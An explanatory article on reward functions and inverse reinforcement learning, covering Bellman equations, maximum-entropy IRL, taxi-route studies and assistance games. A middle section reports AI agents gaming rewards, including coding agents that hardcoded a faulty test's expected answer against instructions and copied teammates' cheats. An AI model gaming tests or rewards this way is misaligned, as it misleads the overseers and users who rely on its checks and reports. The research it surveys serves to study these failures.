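# Learning reward functions instead of writing them: inverse reinforcement learning and its difficulties

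## What a reward function is and why it is hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or to each action taken in a state. These numbers, which somebody has to supply, are the only definition of success. A reward function for chess takes one line of code, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people would like machines to do, so researchers have looked for ways to learn it instead. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

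### States, actions and values

Both fields describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transition dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. Suppose someone cycles to work on an old bicycle. Each morning the bicycle is in one of two states, sound or worn, and the rider has two possible actions: ride it, or leave it at the repair shop and take the bus. The rider's reward is 10 points for riding the sound bicycle, 3 for riding the worn one and 0 for taking the bus.

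The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Here, riding a sound bicycle leaves it worn the next morning half the time, a worn one stays worn until somebody repairs it, and the shop always returns it sound. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. Here it is 0.5, so 10 points tomorrow count as 5 today.

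A policy is the rule by which the rider picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the rider can expect from there on, with each day's reward discounted once for every day of waiting. A value function gives that total for every state, and the best policy makes it as large as possible. Adding up an endless future sounds hopeless, but the sum folds up neatly, because the value of today's state is just today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever tomorrow begins. For the best policy this gives the Bellman equation:

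V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and p is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The quantity in brackets is called Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

The equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it from any starting guess, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Starting from zero for both states of the bicycle, the first pass gives 10 for sound and 3 for worn. At this point, riding the worn bicycle looks better than repairing it, because repair earns no immediate reward. The second pass gives 13.25 and 5, and repairing now looks better. The values converge to 16 and 8. With a worn bicycle, riding is then worth 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 and repairing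 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the best policy is to repair. If the discount factor drops to 0.3, riding becomes the better choice (about 4.3, against 3.8 for repairing), even though the rewards are the same.

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities. In Q-learning, one standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action. After every step, it moves that estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state.

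### Soft-optimal choice

Ties aside, the best policy in an MDP picks one action in each state and picks it every time. People don't behave like that. If the rider repairs the worn bicycle on some mornings and rides it on others, the model assigns that record a probability of zero, which makes it useless for learning anything from the record. The usual remedy is soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

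probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all the available actions, and σ is the temperature. With the values above and a temperature of 1, the rider repairs with probability exp(8) ÷ (exp(8) + exp(7)), or about 73 per cent. Only the gap of one point matters; values of 108 and 107 would give the same answer. At a temperature of 0.25 the figure is 98 per cent, and at 5 it is 55 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. (Strictly, the Q values should allow for the rider choosing softly tomorrow as well. That means replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with σ · log Σ exp(Q/σ), and it brings the 73 down to about 70.)

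Rawat and Rust describe two different ways to derive the formula. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them but that the observer misses part of what they care about, such as a headache or the look of the sky. Under this assumption, the odd-looking choice was not a mistake. If the missing part follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the formula follows exactly. Machine learning researchers derive it by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, which keeps an agent exploring.

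### Why written rewards go wrong

A reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Even Go is more complicated. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) points out that Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, and programmers had to pick one that a computer could score. Nobody has a similarly simple reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

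Designers instead reward something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. Suppose a fitness app gives the cyclist 10 points for every ride, whether the bicycle is sound or worn. The app's rewards differ from the cyclist's real rewards in only one number, but the best policy under the app's rewards is never to have the bicycle repaired.

Professional work has the same trouble. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that the reward functions in 13 of them rewarded behaviour thought to help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as results. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Most of the reward functions failed other checks of whether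 they ranked drives as people would and whether they tolerated an acceptable amount of risk. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the reward by trial and error, adjusting the numbers after watching what the agent did.

Designers keep adding such hints, known as reward shaping, because they can speed up learning. Mathewson notes that OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned about ten times more slowly when it was trained on wins and losses alone. Sony's Gran Turismo racer learned quickly from a reward for progress round the track, but it followed fast opponents instead of passing them, so the designers had to add a separate reward for overtaking. Some shaping terms provably leave the best policy unchanged, but most of those that Knox and colleagues found came with no such guarantee.

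A reward function can also fail in situations its designer did not foresee. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observe that a designer checks a reward against particular training scenarios, and that optimising the same reward elsewhere, such as on a new kind of terrain, may produce unwanted behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. A better learning algorithm does not solve the problem, because it can find an intricate exploit of a small mistake in the reward where a weaker one would have missed it and stayed closer to the intended behaviour.

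A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) supports this. The paper calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, discounted over time, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, and the agent may mix its actions at random in any proportion, some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers the return on the other. So a stand-in that is not constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable stand-in does exist; *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026)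 restates this result in corrected form, for policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line. The theorem proves that a policy change can raise the stand-in return while lowering the true return, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a change.

Language models now also write reward code, and it typically scores far better than human-written code. Usually a model proposes a reward, researchers train a policy on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots and finds that policies can score highly while behaving strangely. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, but the researchers also scripted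 policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored comparably, so the flaw is in the benchmark's reward, not in the training. Another policy, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Two cases, ten years apart

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward function without doing what the reward was meant to capture. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent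 more than human players.

In 2026, agents write software and are often scored by automated tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or cheat by writing code to return the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent.

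Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Lone agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Models differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

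The reason the cheat spread is not fully settled. Agents may have taken the label "accepted" as permission, since the identical code spread much less without it. But they could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest program could pass, which would explain why so many copied cheats marked as rejected. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every model had fixed weights, so the results are evidence about agents gaming a check they face, not about what training on a bad check would do.

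AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a remake of the boat race. The agent moves on a grid and is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score tracks its actual progress. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted these environments for language models, which see the grid as text. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, stepped back and forth between two cells. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the written reward. That reward rose to about 22, but the hidden score ended near 0, when completing laps would have brought it to about 50. Laps would have earned more of the written reward too. The 2016 boat's loop really did score higher than finishing the race, whereas these models settled on the first behavior that was rewarded and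 never tried a lap. The faulty reward made stepping back and forth attractive, and poor exploration kept the models from finding something better.

### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

The scoring is flawed in all these cases, but agents also behave in unintended ways when the scoring is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong lesson from its training.

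In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to a random position, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a starker case, from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When paired with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

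Language models do this too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) used training questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the model learned to pursue the answer's position rather than its content. To study which wrong goal an agent picks up, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. When later offered pairs of objects, the agents chose more by shape than by colour, and preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. These are toy mazes, but most large AI systems also go through several stages of training.

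The border between the two failures depends somewhat on definitions. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task, and on that usage a coin that never moves is a specification error. For anyone hoping to fix matters by improving the reward function, though, the distinction holds. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" paid exactly the same in every training level, and the researchers had already written the correct one. Had they learned it from perfect data instead, they would have handed the same numbers to the same training process and got the same agent. Learning a better reward addresses only the first failure. (An agent that solved the Bellman equation afresh in each new level, with the coin reward in hand, would go to the coin. The second failure belongs to policies that training has fixed in advance.)

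### Other places a reward could come from

If designers cannot reliably write the reward function, it has to come from somewhere else. An algorithm might infer people's goals from records of their behaviour, or learn the reward from a person who compares, corrects or answers questions while the agent learns. A program might instead compute a grounded reward from signals in the environment, using the measured consequences of an action rather than anyone's judgement of it beforehand. Evolution or a search program might also find a reward function by trying many and keeping those whose agents do best on an outer measure of success, called the fitness function. Some critics think that no rule assigning numbers to states and actions can represent human values, wherever the numbers come from.

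## The case for inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the observation that people can often show what they want even when they cannot specify it. Most drivers can choose a sensible route across their own city, but hardly any could write down how many minutes of delay a quieter road is worth to them. Stuart Russell proposed IRL in a short 1998 conference paper, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formalised the problem and presented the first algorithms for it.

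One intended use of inverse reinforcement learning was to study people and animals. A biologist who models a foraging bee as a reinforcement learner has to assume some reward, usually a function of the nectar it collects. But a real bee may also weigh distance, wind and the risk of predators, and nobody can guess in advance how much each one matters. The other use was to build machines that do a job as well as the person they learned it from.

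For the second use, an alternative is imitation learning, which fits a policy directly to records of what people did in each state and needs no theory of what they want. But a reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior", as Ng and Russell wrote in a passage that Rawat and Rust quote. A policy for driving in a city has to give a turn for every junction and every destination, whereas a reward might need only a few dozen numbers, such as the weights on a minute of travel, a left turn and a mile of motorway.

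A reward also stays useful when the situation changes. If a road closes, a planner that has the reward can work out a new route, whereas a copied policy is no help unless someone recorded a demonstration of the diversion. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where the traffic is different each time and repeating an expert's exact path would not work.

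All of this assumes that behaviour depends on the reward in some known way. Every IRL method makes such an assumption, called a behavioural model. The earliest methods assumed that people choose optimally, and most later ones assume soft-optimal choice.

### Forerunners in control theory and economics

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in his 1964 paper "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?" A linear controller, such as a simple autopilot, corrects in proportion to how far the system is off course. Kalman wanted to know which cost functions, quadratic in the error and the control effort, such a controller minimises. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit him with solving the case of a single control input.

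In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference, which treats what people buy as evidence of what they prefer. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has shown a preference for the first. In 1987, John Rust applied the same kind of inference to choices whose consequences play out over years. He studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*, Zurcher decided each month whether to keep a bus's engine going with routine maintenance or pay a large one-off cost to replace it. Rust estimated the payoffs that made Zurcher's actual decisions most probable.

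Economists want such estimates so that they can predict what people would do under rules nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose study Rawat and Rust describe, inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions. A purely descriptive model of how Danes behave under the present tax could not have made these predictions, though they depend on the inferred preferences being right.

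### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case. The observer knows the transition dynamics and the person's whole policy, the person behaves optimally, and the reward R depends only on the state. Write P for the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, Pₐ for the table under some other action a, and V for the list of state values under the observed policy. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation has no maximum in it and becomes a set of linear equations with a direct solution (I is the identity matrix):

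V = R + γPV, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve on it. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the person does next, so it drops out of the comparison, and only the value of the next state matters. The observed action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, or PV ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, by the steps that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students:

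(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, because it makes the left-hand side zero. Every policy then earns zero reward, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

The cyclist from the previous section shows how loose the condition can be. The rider rides a sound bicycle and repairs a worn one, and the reward there depended on the action as well as the state, so the comparison has to include the immediate reward. Fix the bus at 0, and let u be the reward for riding the sound bicycle and w the reward for riding the worn one. Under the observed policy a sound bicycle is worth 1.6u and a worn one 0.8u. Repairing a worn bicycle is at least as good as riding it if 0.8u ≥ w + 0.4u, which comes down to w ≤ 0.4u. Riding a sound bicycle is at least as good as taking the bus if u is not negative. Nothing else follows from the behaviour.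 The true rewards, 10 and 3, pass both tests, but so do 10 and −1,000, and so do 0 and 0. (If the reward could depend only on the state, the rider's policy would fit nothing but constant rewards. Sending a sound bicycle to the shop would be a free way of keeping it sound, so riding it would make sense only for someone who didn't care which state it was in.)

Ng and Russell therefore chose, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, summed over all states. According to slides from Brown University (2024), the rewards need an upper limit, since otherwise doubling them all would double the margin, and a penalty on their size favours solutions in which most rewards are zero. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the answer efficiently.

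For the cyclist, the total margin is 0.8u on sound mornings plus 0.4u − w on worn ones. If rewards may run from −10 to 10, the widest margin comes from u = 10 and w = −10, which makes riding the worn bicycle as bad as riding the sound one is good. A stronger penalty on the size of the rewards moves w to 0, and a still stronger one makes every reward zero. No setting gives the true value of 3. Ng and Russell called their rules "natural heuristics", which is a fair description. The rules get rid of the zero solution by selecting rewards that make the person's choices look as clear-cut as possible, though real choices are often not clear-cut.

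### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by not trying to recover the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, lane and distance from the car in front, with unknown weights θ. The expected return of a policy is then the dot product of θ and the policy's expected feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature over time. If a learner's feature counts equal the expert's, its expected return equals the expert's, whatever θ is. If the counts are only close, the returns are also close, as long as the weights are not too large.

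In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then trains a new policy to be optimal for those weights. When no weights give the expert more than a small advantage, some mixture of these policies must nearly match the expert's feature counts. This guarantees performance close to the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

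The guarantee covers only the listed features. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that one. By Abbeel and Ng's theorem, this is as good as the real driver's month if interstate miles and bridges are all that matters. Other things obviously matter too, but these feature counts leave them out. Adding features helps, though many different mixtures of behaviour will usually still give the same totals.

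Feature matching also loses the advantage that Ng and Russell claimed for rewards. A learner that matches the expert's feature totals on today's roads has a good policy for those roads. But if the weights it found are wrong, planning with them may produce poor routes when a bridge closes.

### Treating the reward as uncertain

Assuming strict optimality also causes problems when people's choices vary. Suppose a driver can take route A in 10 minutes or route B in 12, and picks A on 80 days out of 100. If every choice was optimal, the driver must be indifferent between the routes, so the only reward that fits gives no weight to time. A more sensible conclusion is that the driver prefers A but does not always choose it.

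An observer can draw that conclusion with Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007). The observer starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible reward function, and assumes soft-optimal choice. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of rewards that made the observed actions likely and lower that of the others. Suppose an observer of the cyclist thinks riding the worn bicycle is equally likely to be worth 3 or 5. If it is worth 3, the rider repairs a worn bicycle on about 73 per cent of mornings (at a temperature of 1). If it is worth 5, riding is the better choice and the rider repairs on only 16 per cent. After three repairs and one ride, the probability that the value is 3 has risen to about 97 per cent, despite the ride.

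Real problems have far too many candidate rewards to check individually, so the method samples them by a random walk that visits probable rewards more often. Rawat and Rust add that Ramachandran and Amir showed that the margin rule picks the single most probable reward under one particular prior, which favours rewards of zero in most places. Bayesian IRL makes the observer state the prior that the margin rule leaves implicit. When two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, only the prior can favour one over the other, however long the observer watches.

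The choice formula in Bayesian IRL can assign different shares of traffic to equally good routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three such routes between two points. At the first junction, one road is route 3 and the other forks later into routes 1 and 2. The formula compares the best outcome in each direction, and because these are equal, it splits the traffic evenly at each junction. Route 3 therefore gets 50 per cent and routes 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. On the return trip, the shares change because the junctions come in a different order, even though the routes are still equally good.

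### Maximum entropy, step by step

Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole routes rather than to turns. Many distributions over routes match a driver's feature counts, and they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The idea, from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to assume nothing beyond what the data require. The month with one absurd trip in circles is a very uneven way of reaching the right totals, so this rule excludes it. When every action has a certain outcome, the solution has a simple form:

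probability of a route = exp(θ · features of the route) ÷ Z

Here θ holds the reward weights, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the possible routes. Routes with equal rewards have equal probability, so the three routes above get a third each in both directions. (This isn't always sensible either. If routes 1 and 2 differed by a single side street, most drivers would think of them as one route.)

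The goal is to find the weights θ that make the observed routes most probable. A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works road by road, repeating three steps.

1. The backward pass starts at the destination, which gets a weight of 1, and works back towards the origin. The weight of a road is the exponential of its reward multiplied by the weight of the junction it leads to. The weight of a junction is the sum of the weights of the roads leaving it. Dividing a road's weight by its junction's weight gives the probability that a driver at that junction takes that road.
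2. The forward pass starts at the origin with a probability of 1 and moves it along the roads in those proportions. Adding up what passes over each road gives the expected number of times a driver uses it, and multiplying by the road's features gives the expected feature counts.
3. The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. The algorithm moves θ a little way in that direction and goes back to the first step.

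When each action has a certain outcome, the objective has a single peak, so small enough steps along the gradient reach it from any starting point. The gradient is zero at the peak, which means that the learner's expected feature counts match the demonstrator's, as Abbeel and Ng wanted.

The driver with two routes makes a small enough example to follow by hand. Let the reward be −θ times the minutes taken. The driver's average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 minutes. At θ = 0, the backward pass gives each route a weight of exp(0) = 1, so each has a probability of one half, and the forward pass gives an expected time of 11 minutes. Because minutes count against the reward, the gradient is 11 − 10.4 = 0.6. It is positive, so θ has to rise. Moving by half the gradient each time gives:

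| θ | Probability of route A | Expected minutes | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 65% | 10.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.45 | 71% | 10.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.69 (the limit) | 80% | 10.40 | 0 |

The limit can also be calculated exactly here. The odds of A against B are exp(2θ), which must equal 80 to 20, so θ = ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. At that value, each extra minute halves a route's odds. If the city opened a third route taking 11 minutes, the predicted shares of trips would be 57 per cent for A, 29 per cent for the new route and 14 per cent for B. A record that the driver took A 80 times would not, by itself, give a forecast for the new route.

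The forecast is right only if the driver cares about minutes. If route A also has fewer traffic lights, we cannot tell from these 100 trips whether the driver chose it for the time or the lights, and the forecast could be wrong for a new route that is quick but full of lights. A different problem arises if behaviour is perfectly consistent. If the driver had picked A on all 100 trips, no finite θ would match, and the algorithm would keep raising θ forever. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* handles this kind of problem by penalising large weights.

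The 2008 method also went wrong where outcomes are uncertain. It weights an action by the average of the exponentials of its possible rewards, and the best case dominates that average. Suppose one road always takes 10 minutes and another takes 5 or 15 with equal chance. At θ = 0.69, the method predicts that drivers will choose the uncertain road 94 per cent of the time, although both journeys average 10 minutes. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the driver's choices, not in the outcomes. The corrected version predicts that each road gets half the traffic, and its backward pass becomes the soft version of the Bellman equation. Both versions need a list of all the states and a model of the transition dynamics. Later researchers developed neural-network and adversarial methods for problems where neither is available.

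### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who had between one month and 40 years of experience. GPS loggers recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 road segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to learn one set of weights for all the drivers, and tested it on the other 7,403. The weights covered 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns.

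Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. This figure is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust report it as nearly 80 per cent of paths. For 53 per cent of trips, the predicted route matched the actual one for at least 90 per cent of the distance.

| Method | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
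|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The reward in the first row is easy to write by hand, and it accounts for most of the performance. Learning the reward added about 6 points to the share of distance matched and 10 points to the share of nearly complete matches. These gains are useful and statistically significant, but on this evidence drivers' rewards were not especially hard to guess. The gap between maximum entropy and the turn-by-turn formula is even smaller.

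*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, which uses the same drivers, bears most directly on Ng and Russell's argument because it compares a learned reward with copied behaviour. The copying models predicted each turn from what drivers had done before at the same junction. The best got 86.2 per cent of turns right, compared with 93.2 per cent for the learned reward, or 91.0 per cent without information on traffic and time of day. Copying did much worse when the destination was specified precisely. It got 85.8 per cent of turns right with the whole map treated as one destination, but only 59.3 per cent with the map divided into four million cells, because there was hardly ever an earlier trip to the same cell to copy. The learned reward could use the exact destination, since a minute of travel counts the same wherever the driver is heading. On whole routes, copying matched only about 62 per cent of the distance,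 well below the fastest-route rule.

The learned reward scored higher on whole routes in this paper, at 82.6 per cent of distance, but the researchers had changed several things at once. They trained on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20, added live traffic reports, and gave each road segment its own extra term in the reward. These segment-specific terms may well improve accuracy in Pittsburgh, but they make the reward much less compact and would be useless in another city. Both papers also measure how well a model predicts taxi drivers, not whether passengers would be better off on the predicted routes. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess. Google Maps has since applied IRL to route recommendation on a much larger scale.

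### The same formula in economics

The maximum-entropy driver and Rust's fleet manager follow the same equation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) called the connection intriguing and called for more exchange between the two fields, and Kang (2026) gives a full proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Economists derive the soft-optimal formula by assuming that private payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, while machine learning researchers derive it by adding a bonus for randomness. It remains to show that the two models also agree about the future. In the economists' model, dynamic discrete choice, the person takes the action with the highest total of Q and private payoff. That total's expected value is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all the actions.

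The maximum-entropy version has no private payoffs. The agent chooses action probabilities q to maximise the average of Q plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero gives log q(a) = Q(a) + a constant, so q(a) is again proportional to exp(Q(a)), and the maximum is again the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(a)) over all actions. Both versions therefore pass the same value back to the previous step. This recursion has only one solution, so they give the same Q values and choice probabilities. The proof fixes the units by assuming that the private payoffs average zero and that the entropy bonus is of matching size. Kang concludes that no one could distinguish the two versions from a record of states and actions, however long.

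But they give different explanations for why the driver took the slower route on 20 days. Economists assume the driver had a good reason on those days, such as a parcel to drop off. In Bayesian IRL, those choices were errors. In the 2008 taxi work, the spread of choices represents the modeller's ignorance, while in later maximum-entropy work the agent is rewarded for randomness itself. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about the entropy of their own policy. They point out that Matějka and McKay (2015) derived the same formula by assuming that learning about one's options takes effort, though only for a single choice, not a sequence.

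The difference matters once somebody acts on the estimate. Suppose a navigation system with θ = 0.69 sends the driver down route A every time. The 100 recorded trips fit two explanations equally well. If the 20 trips on B were errors, the system cuts the average trip from 10.4 minutes to 10, saving 24 seconds. If the driver had good reasons for them, losing the choice leaves the driver worse off by ln(1.25)/θ minutes a trip, or about 19 seconds.

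## The case for learning rewards through interaction and other evidence

The navigation system could ask the driver whether the 20 trips on the slower route were mistakes, or it could suggest the faster route and note when the driver ignores the suggestion. Standard IRL does neither, because it treats the person as doing a task with no machine present.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two flaws in this arrangement. The first is that a robot that infers a person's reward from their morning routine, and adopts it as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot a permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and letting it learn what that reward is. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches an onlooker very little.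 A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does.

People also reveal information about the reward without meaning to. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that someone who switches a robot off in a panic reveals that whatever it was about to do was very bad. Even a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence of what people want, because someone must have lined them up. On this view, a machine should stay uncertain about the reward and treat everything people do as information about it.

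### Assistance games

The formal model is a cooperative game between a human H and a machine R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most later papers call it an assistance game. It has the following parts:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, transition dynamics and discount factor, as in an MDP, except that T depends on both players' actions. A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the machine. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, and r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward. P₀ is a joint probability distribution over the starting state and θ. At the start, θ is drawn from P₀, and only the human learns its value. At every step, both players see the state, act and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the machine has to choose its actions based only on the history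 of states and actions.

Nothing in the definition tells the human to teach or the machine to learn. Both do so in the best joint plan, because a better-informed machine earns more for the two of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the machine doesn't need to remember the whole history. Its current probabilities for each θ are enough, which makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information in general, though still hard. (The model does assume that some θ exists, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one.)

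### Why an expert demonstration can be bad teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with an example about making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The machine watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

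Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignored the machine would make two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that assumes expert behaviour would infer only that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth 1, but the machine infers that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. In general, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so the human should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

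The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the learner found out about little else. A demonstration designed to teach visited both good areas, and the learner then earned more reward, even though it used ordinary maximum entropy IRL. So IRL can do better with demonstrations that violate its assumption. The learner did best when it expected a moderate amount of error, because if it expected perfect behaviour, too many rewards predicted the same path. The teachers were programs, though, and people may not teach this well.

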